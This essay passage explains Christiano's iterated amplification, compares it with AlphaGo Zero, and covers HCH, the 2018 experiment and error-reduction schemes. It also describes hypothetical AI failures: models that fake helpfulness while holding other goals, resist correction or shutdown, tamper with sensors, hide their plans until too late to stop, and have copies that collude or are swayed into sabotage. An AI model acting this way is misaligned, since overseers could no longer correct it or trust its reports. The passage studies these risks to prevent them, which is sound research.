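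Christiano gave a rough account of how this might happen. Early in training, the networks contain a mixture of rules of thumb that happen to correlate with high scores. Later they begin to reason about outcomes, with these rules of thumb as their goals. Learning to pursue such a mixture is probably easier than learning exactly what people want, which is complicated. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but they came to care about many other things.

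Further training rewards an increasingly precise understanding of what people want. A network can use that understanding because it has come to share their goals, or because appearing helpful serves the goals it already has. These two cases look the same during training. Christiano expected some of each, which would produce a model with somewhat wrong goals and a practical reason to seem helpful. If a change in conditions removed that reason, many systems might stop cooperating at once, because they would have similar training and face the same change.

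Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning systems, uses addictive drugs to illustrate the difference between reward and learned value. Many people refuse to try such drugs because they don't want to become addicted. A drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but they decide before that reward occurs, using a learned estimate of what is good. Most of us would call this wise, but a programmer who had written the reward function would find the learner deliberately avoiding what the function rewards.

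Training likewise corrects a program's value function only after the program has acted on it. This works in games because the program can lose and play again. But if an AI system copies itself to a server that its developers don't control, a correction afterwards comes too late.

Wrong goals are the most speculative of the three failures, because the argument for them depends on what kind of reasoning large networks learn, and Christiano called it a complicated question. By contrast, the way the benchmark works leads almost directly to a search that finds highly rated but worthless plans, and the Countdown experiment produced a small case of this.

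### What self-play implies for a safe method

The strengths and weaknesses of self-play programs help to show what a safe replacement for the benchmark would have to do.

The replacement can't just imitate unaided people. In Go, the self-taught program beat the one trained on human games. Silver and Sutton argue more generally that imitating humans probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects. They cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. Christiano had made a related point in 2017, that human judgement works as a training standard only up to human level. A competitive method therefore needs a source of training targets better than one person working alone.

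It also needs a better judge than one person. In Go it doesn't matter whether anyone understands a move, because the rules determine who won. Without such rules, someone has to assess the move or its consequences. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* gives the example of a painting. A person can tell by looking whether it is attractive, but they would need to know where its ideas came from to tell whether it is derivative. Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. Christiano argues that a lone human overseer would eventually fail. It is a further step to conclude that the overseer needs help from systems about as capable as the one being judged, and this step assumes that no simpler check exists. Some tasks do have a simpler check, such as writing proofs in Lean.

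Christiano argued in his post on AlphaGo Zero that the search must also preserve alignment, because the policy learns any change in aims that the search introduces. Inspecting only the finished system would leave the source of the problem in place. Christiano preferred to replace the search with a group of people or AI systems working together. He considered it an open question whether such a group would act on the same preferences as its members, and whether it would improve on a single member enough to justify the effort of coordination.

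Finally, good average performance does not make a system safe. Christiano argued in 2017 that ordinary machine learning improves average results on the training data but allows a system to behave arbitrarily badly in rare cases. KataGo is a clear example, since it was superhuman and still lost to an adversary that amateurs can beat. The attack came five years after he wrote, however, so the connection with his argument is an inference. The example also supports only part of what he feared. KataGo was still playing to win when it misjudged the ring of stones, so it failed through lack of competence, which gives no evidence about whether an AI system's goals would change in rare situations.

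### Does a safe method need to meet such strict demands?

Christiano admitted that it might be impossible to meet all three demands. He saw no fundamental obstacle, and he thought finding one would help researchers decide which demand to relax.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted this in a comment on the post. He agreed that systems meeting the demands would be safe, but he didn't think a good outcome strictly required them. His main concern was that researchers might spend years looking for a method they knew to be robust without ever finding one or proving that none exists. If the systems people actually built turned out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, even though nobody could have shown this in advance, most of that work would have been useless.

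This came from Shah's pessimism about conceptual thinking, which he saw as the main way to discover a fundamental obstacle. Theory and experiments can give researchers a sense of what is hard, but he thought the real world was too complicated for them to provide the settled knowledge Christiano wanted. He held this view less firmly because conceptual thinking had been very important in a few cases.

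Later research on Go fits Shah's description quite well. All three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested failed against new attacks, but they found no reason why a defence must be impossible. Go also shows the risk in Shah's more hopeful possibility, because KataGo's weakness stayed hidden until someone searched for it. Whether this risk matters for other systems depends on how much harm a single failure can do and whether anyone is looking for one.

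Even if researchers solved every problem they were then working on in adversarial training, interpretability and verification, Shah also couldn't see how this would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust. The objection therefore applies to Christiano's own proposal as much as to the benchmark.

### Could rewards come from experience instead?

Silver and Sutton propose changing where the reward comes from. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the consequences. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, while a grounded reward would depend on whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty.

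A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines many of them according to what the user wants. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. Training then has two levels. The agent learns to increase the reward, and the system adjusts how the measurements are combined to improve the satisfaction that the user reports. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning.

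They think this could make agents safer in one respect, because people can correct a bad reward function over time. If a system began making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people revise the goals they set one another, and acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect some risks to increase, because agents that act independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But real experiments take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement.

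In the benchmark, people score predicted observations, and the predictions may be wrong. Grounded rewards would remove this weakness by using what actually happened, but they would still depend on measurements. An agent rewarded for a healthy heart rate can improve the user's fitness or interfere with the heart monitor, as in the water example.

In a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind could become far more capable than people and will probably need long-term goals. But he thinks the proposed rewards would make them dangerous. An agent that cared only about the fitness measurements would force its user to exercise without end if it could, and would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Adjusting the combination of measurements does not help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

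He also disputes that people could keep correcting the reward. Silver and Sutton's paperclip system avoids disaster only if it lets people do this. With present systems, developers notice unwanted behaviour, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems. But an agent that is good enough at planning will treat a possible correction like any other obstacle to its plans, and it might hide its intentions until the developers could no longer stop it.

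Rewarding an agent only for what happens in the next hour would give it less reason to plan a takeover. Byrnes thinks this would also remove its ability to make good long-term plans, which is one of the main attractions of the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. In Christiano's terms, the method would be safer but no longer competitive.

No experiment has settled this disagreement, because nobody has built the kind of agent they are discussing. Silver and Sutton only sketch a reward function. Byrnes supports his claim that all such rewards are dangerous with examples, not a proof. But he believes a safe reward function probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind. He thinks the human brain's reward function makes kindness and following social norms seem good in themselves, but that nobody yet knows how. He doesn't regard the apparent kindness of current language models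 as evidence about these agents, because the models get most of their behaviour from human text.

A commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested that developers may have to solve much of the problem anyway, because a system that cheats on its training tasks won't become extremely capable. Byrnes expected developers to correct obvious lying and cheating in current models quite soon, but he is concerned about agents that can anticipate the correction.

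Byrnes also argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that using AIs to help supervise other AIs is unlikely to help with the next kind of AI. Iterated amplification depends on this kind of supervision, so if he is right, it could not make a system like Christiano's benchmark safe.

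## How does iterated amplification change the training loop?

Christiano's benchmark uses search to find what people will score highly. Iterated amplification keeps the training loop but replaces that search with a person who consults copies of the model.

### The two loops side by side

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | A network that suggests moves and estimates who will win | A model that answers questions directly |
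| Improvement step | A tree search that runs 1,600 simulations per move with the network | A person who asks copies of the model several subquestions |
| Training target | The search's visit shares and the winner of the game | The person's answer after seeing the subanswers |
| Source of the goal | The rules of Go | The way the person splits questions and combines answers |
| Stopping point | The search no longer changes the network's choices | The model already answers as a person consulting it would |

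The important difference is where the goal comes from. If the programmers reversed the rule that determines the winner in Go, AlphaGo Zero would learn to lose, just as Samuel's program would have learned to give its pieces away. In amplification, the goal is implicit in the person's decisions, so there is no such rule to reverse.

Christiano and colleagues, who call the model X, use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person might ask copies of X how useful each design is, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Suppose the answers are that design A costs a fifth more than B and saves the average passenger four minutes a day. The person still has to decide whether four minutes are worth the money, and a thriftier person could choose B from the same answers. X is trained on the final decisions, so it learns the person's priorities and omissions along with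 how to compare designs. If the person never asks about noise, for example, X will learn to leave noise out of the comparison.

Each round of amplification only has to improve on the model X a little. If ten copies and a person do 10 per cent better together than one copy alone, X can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues think this is easier to achieve than good teamwork among people. The copies don't have to work at the same time, so amplification can also suit tasks that extra staff wouldn't speed up. The researchers also don't expect the office politics that hamper human organisations, because training rewards each copy only for solving the problem it receives.

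### The algorithm

The 2018 paper calls the person H and writes $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)$ for the team of H and several copies of X. When the team receives a question $Q$, H thinks of a useful subquestion $Q_1$, and a copy of X answers it with $A_1$. H reads $A_1$ before choosing $Q_2$. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes the final answer $A$.

X would need far more of these answers than a person could write. Christiano and colleagues therefore train another model, H′, to imitate H's part in the team. They expected H′ to need much less data than X because H′ only learns which subquestions to ask and what to do with the replies. AlphaGo Zero has nothing like H′ because its search is already a program, which can run as often as training requires.

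Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with the help of X, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains to predict H's decisions in those records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X trains to produce the answers from step 3 directly, without seeing the subquestions.

H has to keep supplying records throughout training because X's answers to subquestions change. Most are nonsense early on and right later, and H′ has to learn how H responds in both cases. Because X keeps changing, the copies of X that help H′ in the experiments use an average of X's recent weights, which keeps the training target from changing abruptly with every update.

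*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a similar shortcut, in which the model can sometimes replace the person, for instance when it is confident of the answer.

### From thirteen steps to single look-ups

One of the paper's test problems is simple enough to follow by hand. A permutation $\sigma$ is a rule that rearranges a set of items. Take this permutation of the numbers 1 to 8:

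| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(x)$ | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The expression $\sigma^{13}(1)$ means the number you reach by starting at 1 and applying the rule 13 times. H can look up a single entry in the table and always gets the correct value. For anything longer, H splits the question in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)))$$

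Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, $\sigma^{13}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x)))$. H asks for $\sigma^6(1)$, then for $\sigma^6$ of whatever comes back, and finishes with one look-up. Splitting every question in this way until only look-ups remain gives:

| Question | How H answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^{13}(1)$ | $\sigma^6(1)=4$, then $\sigma^6(4)=2$, then look up $\sigma(2)$ | 7 |
| $\sigma^6(1)$ | $\sigma^3(1)=8$, then $\sigma^3(8)$ | 4 |
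| $\sigma^6(4)$ | $\sigma^3(4)=5$, then $\sigma^3(5)$ | 2 |
| $\sigma^3(1)$ | look up 1 → 5 → 3 → 8 | 8 |
| $\sigma^3(8)$ | look up 8 → 2 → 7 → 4 | 4 |
| $\sigma^3(4)$ | look up 4 → 6 → 1 → 5 | 5 |
| $\sigma^3(5)$ | look up 5 → 3 → 8 → 2 | 2 |

That is seven questions and 13 look-ups. Training never works through the whole table at once. Each time the team answers a question, H splits it only one level down, and X has to answer the subquestions from what it has already learned. An untrained X gets $\sigma^6(1)$ wrong, so at first the team's answer to $\sigma^{13}(1)$ is worthless as a target. The team can answer $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^3$ correctly, though, because H needs only look-ups for those. X therefore learns in this order:

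| Stage | Powers that X learns | Help that H needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | Look-ups only |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | X's answers for powers 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | X's answers for powers 4 to 7 |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | X's answers for powers 8 to 15 |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | X's answers for powers 16 to 31 |

At stage 1, X learns to answer $\sigma^3(1)$ directly. At stage 2, H can combine two such answers into a correct target for $\sigma^6(1)$, and at stage 3 H can do the same for $\sigma^{13}(1)$. By the end, X answers all three questions directly. The stages overlap in practice because the training questions include every power from the start.

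X can't memorise that $\sigma^{13}(1)$ is 7. The system draws a new permutation for each set of questions and gives X the full list of entries, so X has to learn a method that works for any list. The splitting only produces training targets, so X need not use H's method, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it might reach the same answers in a quite different way. They considered this freedom important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

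### HCH, the idealised end point

Suppose that X starts out useless and that each person consults two copies of it. After one round, X imitates a person working alone. After two rounds, it imitates a person with two such helpers, a team of three. After $n$ rounds, if each imitation is perfect, it imitates a team of $2^n-1$ people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. The permutation follows the same pattern, since X needs three stages to learn $\sigma^{13}$ and the full table contains seven questions.

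Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". It is a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would answer it if they had the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. In the notation of the algorithm,

$$\mathrm{HCH}=\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(\mathrm{HCH})$$

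HCH can't be built in practice. Hubinger notes that training would reach it only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time. But the concept lets researchers ask whether the goal of training is worth reaching separately from whether training works. If HCH itself would give dangerous answers or fail to solve some problem, better training can't fix that, because even a model that imitates HCH perfectly would have the same flaw.

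Hubinger hopes HCH will be safe because it contains only people, and developers can control who they are and how they work. He accepts that those people could still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. Whether HCH would be capable enough depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some tasks need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, iterated amplification will fail at them.

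It is hard to have reliable intuitions about such a tree, even a finite one. A tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and may pass down ten questions, contains about 1.1 billion people. One optimistic guess is that they could start without any calculus and work out general relativity. But none of them would have time to become fluent even in calculus, so the knowledge would have to exist in the messages between people who each understand a small part.

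HCH also has a unique answer only if the questions eventually get easier. If the person passes every question on unchanged and repeats the answer that comes back, X and the team agree whatever X says, so training corrects nothing. AlphaGo Zero's loop can also stop at a network that plays badly if its search fails to find improvements, but further games can still expose errors in the network's estimates of who will win.

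### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five problems, using a short program in the role of H. For each problem, X received a set of facts, such as the entries of a permutation or the connections in a network, and answered questions about them.

| Problem | What X has to find | Calls to the program that splits questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
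| Permutation powering | The result of applying a permutation up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The number of steps from one point to another | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model with supervised learning, which means giving it the correct answers. This took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification also solved all five problems, with at worst a modest increase in the number of training steps, although X never saw a correct answer that it hadn't helped to produce. The aim was only to come close to supervised learning, which has more information.

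The 6,000 to 24,000 calls measure how much outside help the system needed, and there were hundreds of times fewer of them than labelled examples. X still trained on a very large number of questions, but H′ provided the answers. So few calls were enough partly because the rule for splitting each problem is only a few lines of code, which left H′ little to learn. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, but they still thought that learning to split problems would generally need much less outside help than learning to solve them from examples.

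Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. Producing one answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′. X then trains on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers takes roughly as much computation as learning from them. Asking a handful of good questions is an improvement step that takes much less computation than AlphaGo Zero's search, provided that H′ can learn to ask them.

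In the training curves for permutations, the team soon answered squares and cubes perfectly, since H could do those alone, and higher powers followed. At every stage, X was slightly less accurate than the team it was imitating, just as AlphaGo Zero's network remained weaker than its own search. The team was slightly less accurate than X had been on the easier questions, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once.

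The shortest-path task required a different kind of splitting. To find the first point on the route from $x$ to $y$, H asks X the same question and gets a candidate. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of $x$, and keeps whichever one X estimates is closer to $y$. (The published listing instead compares each candidate's distance from one of the candidates, presumably by mistake.) Because the subquestion is no easier than the original, the answers improve through trial and comparison. This is the closest the experiment comes to tree search, since X both suggests moves and evaluates them. However, X can also learn from its own mistaken estimates, and the look-ups of actual connections are the only source of facts about the graph.

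### What the experiment leaves open

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a program split the questions in their experiment, so it provides no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messier way people would do it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as in its very early stages and said that using an actual person would introduce complications.

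The announcement also gives a hypothetical real-world example. A person asked to defend a computer network could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After further splitting, someone would only have to say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can split the tasks and do the smallest ones, which is true by design in the permutation problem.

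All five problems also have correct answers that a computer can work out. This let the team measure success, but they didn't test the method on the problems it is meant for, which have no such answers. The problems didn't require value judgements like those in the transit example, since a permutation, for instance, has only one correct result. The experiment therefore shows X learning a skill from the way H combines answers, but doesn't test whether X can learn someone's priorities the same way.

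The team also simplified the choice of training questions. If X practised only on $\sigma^{13}$, it would never learn $\sigma^6$ and couldn't answer H's subquestions. The team avoided this by giving each of the five ranges of powers an equal share of the questions. For a task like designing a transit system, nobody knows in advance which subquestions will come up, so the developers would have to build a suitable collection as they went along.

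Finally, X learned by copying answers, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use the team's judgements to train a reward function, which X would learn to maximise. Christiano has since said he prefers to train X to maximise the overseer's approval. This would again make X search for whatever scores highly, though the score now comes from a person with many assistants instead of a person alone.

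### The planned repair of the benchmark

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano describes the long-term goal as finding an aligned version of each powerful AI technique that works nearly as well as the original. At the time, he was looking for aligned versions of two kinds of reinforcement learning, one that learns without a model of the world and one that plans with a model, like AlphaZero. His benchmark is the planning kind, and in March 2018 he outlined how he would make it safe.

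His plan uses amplification to produce both the world model and the reward function. A team of a person and many copies of a model would work out what an action is likely to cause and how good that would be, and fast models would learn to reproduce the team's conclusions. A search would then use these predictions and scores, whereas in his post on AlphaGo Zero the team replaced the search itself.

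In the water-supply example, the benchmark's scorers saw perfect sensor readings and gave the tampering plan a 10. An amplified overseer could ask one copy what each step of the plan does to the sensors, another whether the readings would look the same if the water were still dirty, and a third to estimate the state of the water without using the sensors. The person who combines the replies then has reason to give the plan a low score, even though no single person could have followed the whole plan.

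This works only if the copies can find out what the planning system has discovered. If the policy has learned that a certain sequence of commands shifts the sensors, and the overseer's team cannot learn this, the plan still gets its 10. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* calls the property the overseer needs "ascription universality". A question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has it.

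Even with better scores, the policy could still pursue goals of its own, so the plan adds training against the worst cases. Developers would look for inputs on which the model behaves badly, train it not to, and combine this with tools for inspecting the network or proving properties of it. In one version Hubinger describes, the amplified overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and the model is trained to lower that estimate while learning to imitate the overseer's answers.

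All of this requires a definition of bad behaviour, which Christiano did not have, though his leading candidate was incorrigibility, meaning that a system resists people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. He also needed the techniques to eliminate every instance of bad behaviour without requiring many more resources, and he listed both as unsolved research problems. He claimed only that his research had a chance of producing a system that does nothing terrible and is nearly as good as the benchmark. A reader commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* quoted Christiano's 2017 estimate that the chance was "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as good as the best agents that learn without a world model.

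### How accurate is the analogy with AlphaGo Zero?

Christiano's account of AlphaGo Zero contains one definite mistake. He described the program's amplification step as tree search "+ using a rollout to see who wins", but AlphaGo Zero doesn't use rollouts, the quick games that earlier Go programs played out to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis list this difference in the announcement that his post links to.

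He may have meant the complete games that AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, whose winners train the value function. But he was describing how the search improves on the network, and the search doesn't play those games to the end. His description fits the original AlphaGo better, but that program would make a poor model for iterated amplification because it added search only after its networks had finished training. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero was new in using search inside the training loop. The analogy depends on that feature, so his mistake doesn't undermine the comparison of the two loops.

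His statement that both of the program's functions learn by supervised learning is compatible with the Go paper's claim that AlphaGo Zero learned solely by reinforcement learning, though the two seem to conflict. Each update trains the network to match a given target, as in supervised learning, but the targets come from the program's own play instead of from a human teacher. Similarly, X's targets come from a team that includes X.

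A more important difference is that amplification has no counterpart to the game results that correct AlphaGo Zero's value function. Silver and colleagues divide their method into two operations: the search improves the policy, and playing the game to its end evaluates it. Amplification corresponds only to the search. If AlphaGo Zero's network misjudges which positions are good, it starts to lose games it predicted it would win, and training on those results corrects it. Amplification produces no such results to correct X if it misjudges what makes a good transit system.

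A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that even a badly played game of Go has a winner, which gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that X lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of why he ran the 2018 experiment. Training was stable on all five problems. In each of them, however, H could look up individual facts and always received the correct value, so every chain of subquestions could end in a true fact. A person asking whether a design serves its passengers well has no such source of reliably correct facts.

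## What keeps the training honest when nobody wins or loses?

Charlie Steiner argued in a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that AlphaGo Zero has an advantage over iterated amplification, because even a badly played game of Go has a winner. Another reader replied that amplification also has contact with reality, because at some point the person has no copy left to consult. Steiner agreed that this helps in collecting training data, but thought the copies still lack anything like the result of a game while they work through a question.

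### Questions that a person can answer alone

In amplification, accurate estimates spread outwards from the facts H can look up and the questions H can answer alone, much as they spread backwards from the end of the game in TD-Gammon.

The shortest-path problem from the 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows how this happens. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, and X starts with wrong estimates of the distance to D. H can look up that C is next to D. For A and B, H adds 1 to X's estimate of the distance from the next point.

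| Distance to D | X's first guess | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From B | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| From A | 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The estimate for A gets much worse at first, because H corrects it with a wrong estimate for B. All three estimates are right after three rounds, once the looked-up fact has reached A.

H could also catch some mistakes directly. If X proposed a first step along a road that didn't exist, H answered with a question mark instead of a distance. But H looked up only whether the road existed, so this check couldn't catch a detour along real roads.

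Christiano and colleagues made the problems harder whenever X matched at least 85 per cent of the team's answers. But a model can agree with its teacher when both are wrong, as happened in R-Zero when the model's most common answer was a mistake. The researchers could rule this out because a computer could solve all five problems. If a person makes a bad value judgement, for example about whether a shorter journey is worth the money, nothing later in training shows that it was wrong.

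### How small errors grow

Even if the person is always right, the copies will sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an answer depends on $n$ steps, each wrong with probability $p$, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the answer is right is $(1-p)^n$. With 64 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, this is $0.99^{64}\approx 0.53$. If each answer combines two from the previous round, six rounds are enough to reach 64 steps.

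An old remedy is to do each step three times and take the majority. Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed it for computers in 1962, using three identical modules and a circuit that passes on the majority's output. The system works if no module fails or if exactly one does, so it fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent, and the chance of getting all 64 steps right rises to 98 per cent. Longer chains need more copies:

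| Steps that must all be right | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 99% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how language models used this kind of voting to solve a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million steps. The system collected at least three answers at every step, chose among them by vote, and finished without a mistake. A few steps needed notably more votes than the rest, which the paper mentions as a possible concern. The model may have tended to repeat the same mistake on those steps.

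The calculation depends on errors being independent, which is doubtful for copies of one network. Suppose the error rate is still 1 per cent, but half the errors come from questions that mislead every copy in the same way. A majority of three then gets all 64 steps right only 72 per cent of the time. Adding more copies barely helps, because the shared errors alone limit the figure to 73 per cent. Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared, the success rate for a majority of three falls from 98 to 92 per cent.

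### Reliability amplification

Iteration makes the requirement stricter, because each round starts with the errors of the last. Suppose every answer in a new round depends on 64 answers from the previous model, and three copies vote on each of those. An initial error rate of 1 per cent grows to 1.9 per cent after one round, 6.5 per cent after two and 55 per cent after three. The 98 per cent success rate is therefore too low for further rounds. With five votes per step, the error rate falls to 0.06 per cent after one round and almost to zero after the next.

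In 2016, Christiano described the general condition for errors to shrink. Amplification multiplies a small error rate by some constant, here 64. If the error-reducing procedure roughly squares the rate, a low enough starting rate will keep shrinking. With three votes and 64 steps, the starting rate has to be below about 0.5 per cent. He called the search for such a procedure reliability amplification.

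He worried less about ordinary mistakes than about the small chance that a copy would turn against the person it was meant to help. In his proposal, three copies discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy goes bad with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that two or more go bad is about $3\varepsilon^2$. The harder case is one bad copy and two good ones, where the good copies have to recognise a good suggestion more often than they would by chance.

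Three computer modules that each answer yes or no always produce a majority, but three copies of an agent that each propose a plan may not. Suppose there are 99 good plans and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. The copies will usually pick three different plans. If they can't agree on which plans are good, the group can't get its error rate below the original 1 per cent.

Long tasks add another difficulty, because choosing one copy's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. If that copy later goes bad, the others can't take over. Christiano therefore wanted the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. He also assumed they would be about equally capable, since a bad copy that was much cleverer than the others could lead them into errors too subtle for them to notice. A copy that spends time criticising others also has less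 time for its own work.

Training a model to maximise a score needs less of this protection than training it to imitate the overseer, because an imitator would copy the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer goes wrong 1 per cent of the time and scores run from 0 to 1, the mistakes change an action's average score by at most 0.01, so a model that learns from the average should still avoid very bad actions.

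### Inputs that mislead every copy

A reader of Christiano's proposal asked why a copy would fail at random. The reader thought particular inputs were more likely to cause the failure, in which case voting would turn a likely failure into a nearly certain one.

Christiano treats this as a separate problem, security amplification, which means making a group harder to mislead than any of its members. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the group. Showing the argument to ten copies doesn't help, because it persuades all of them.

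His solution is to keep every copy from seeing the whole argument. Suppose a copy misbehaves whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". The system could show each word to a different copy, and other copies could ask those copies what their words mean and where they appear in the sentence. Together, the copies might work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the whole phrase.

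To make this more precise, Christiano measures the complexity of a question by how unlikely a person would be to produce it when asked for a random question:

$$k(Q)=-\log_2\mu(Q)$$

Here $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of producing question $Q$. The team splits questions until they are too simple to split further. If every input that can mislead a copy is more complex than these final questions, no copy has to read an input that could mislead it.

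Splitting lowers complexity when many questions lead to the same subquestion. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano supposes that half the time the person picks a random question and then a random part of it. If every question has 16 parts, a subquestion is at least 1/32 as likely as all the questions that lead to it combined. Suppose 1,000 questions lead to it, each with a probability of one in a million. The subquestion then has a probability of at least 1 in 32,000, so its complexity is at most about 15 bits, compared with about 20 for each original question.

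Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition, but it suggests a test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce two million. Looking for attacks deliberately might be 10 to 1,000 times as effective as writing questions at random, so a team could check whether 100 million random questions are likely to contain an attack. Christiano would have felt fairly safe with 100 million questions and quite unsafe with $10^{30}$, but he didn't know where in between the attacks would start.

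Splitting inputs among a team sacrifices some abilities. For example, a team that splits up a sentence translates it badly because a good translator reads the whole sentence, and after enough splitting the team may have to resort to looking up words in a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this if the weakened team could still learn to use outside experts and sources. He later added to his original post that splitting inputs this way could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

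Related experiments on language models let a single model think longer instead of dividing the input. OpenAI's *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that giving two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation per answer made many kinds of attack less successful, often reducing their success rate to nearly zero. The abstract also mentions "important exceptions". Exceptions can be serious, as with KataGo, which still lost most of its games to the adversary when it searched ten million positions per move.

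### A model that helps to score itself

The errors discussed so far come from chance or from outside. Training can also produce them if the model helps decide its own score. Christiano described this danger in 2017, when he considered a version of the method in which a person uses copies of the model to evaluate its answers.

Suppose X proposes transit designs, and copies of X report on them to the person who scores them. If the copies have come to praise designs that exaggerate passenger numbers, and the person trusts their reports, an exaggerated design might get 10 points and an honest one 5. Training then makes X exaggerate more. If the person also uses copies to evaluate the reports, those copies approve of the misleading praise, and training reinforces that too. The copies now follow a convention, like drivers who all keep left, and none of them would gain by being the only one to break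 it.

One of Christiano's remedies is for the person sometimes to decide without the copies. Suppose that, alone, they would give the exaggerated design 2 points and the honest one 7. If they decide alone in a fraction $f$ of cases, the average scores are

$$\text{exaggerated: } 10-8f,\qquad \text{honest: } 5+2f$$

With these numbers, the honest design scores higher only if $f$ is greater than one half, so the person has to decide alone quite often. They also have to notice the exaggeration without help. If a question is too hard for them, they might give both designs the same score, and the method would then depend on X staying honest because it had learned to be honest on easier questions.

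The other remedy is to consult an older version of the model, just as developers of self-play programs keep a pool of old opponents. An older version that has not learned to praise exaggeration will flag the exaggeration. This fails if the habit developed so slowly that the older version already had it.

Both remedies bring back something like a sequence of separate models, each supervised by the one before. Christiano had hoped to avoid this because training many models could take much longer. But if each model takes a fifth as long to train as the next, the whole sequence takes only 25 per cent longer than the last model alone. Even so, he thought a single model that keeps learning was more practical.

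The 2018 experiment used a mild form of the second remedy by averaging the model's weights over about the last 1,000 training batches. Christiano and colleagues reported that early tests suggested this made training more stable. But their model learned by copying answers and had no score to raise, so the experiment did not test whether such a delay prevents manipulation.

### The argument that each round preserves alignment

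Christiano's case for the safety of the whole process is an argument by induction. It starts with a well-meaning person, H, and follows the sequence

$$H\;\to\;A_1\;\to\;\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(A_1)\;\to\;A_2\;\to\;\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(A_2)\;\to\;\cdots$$

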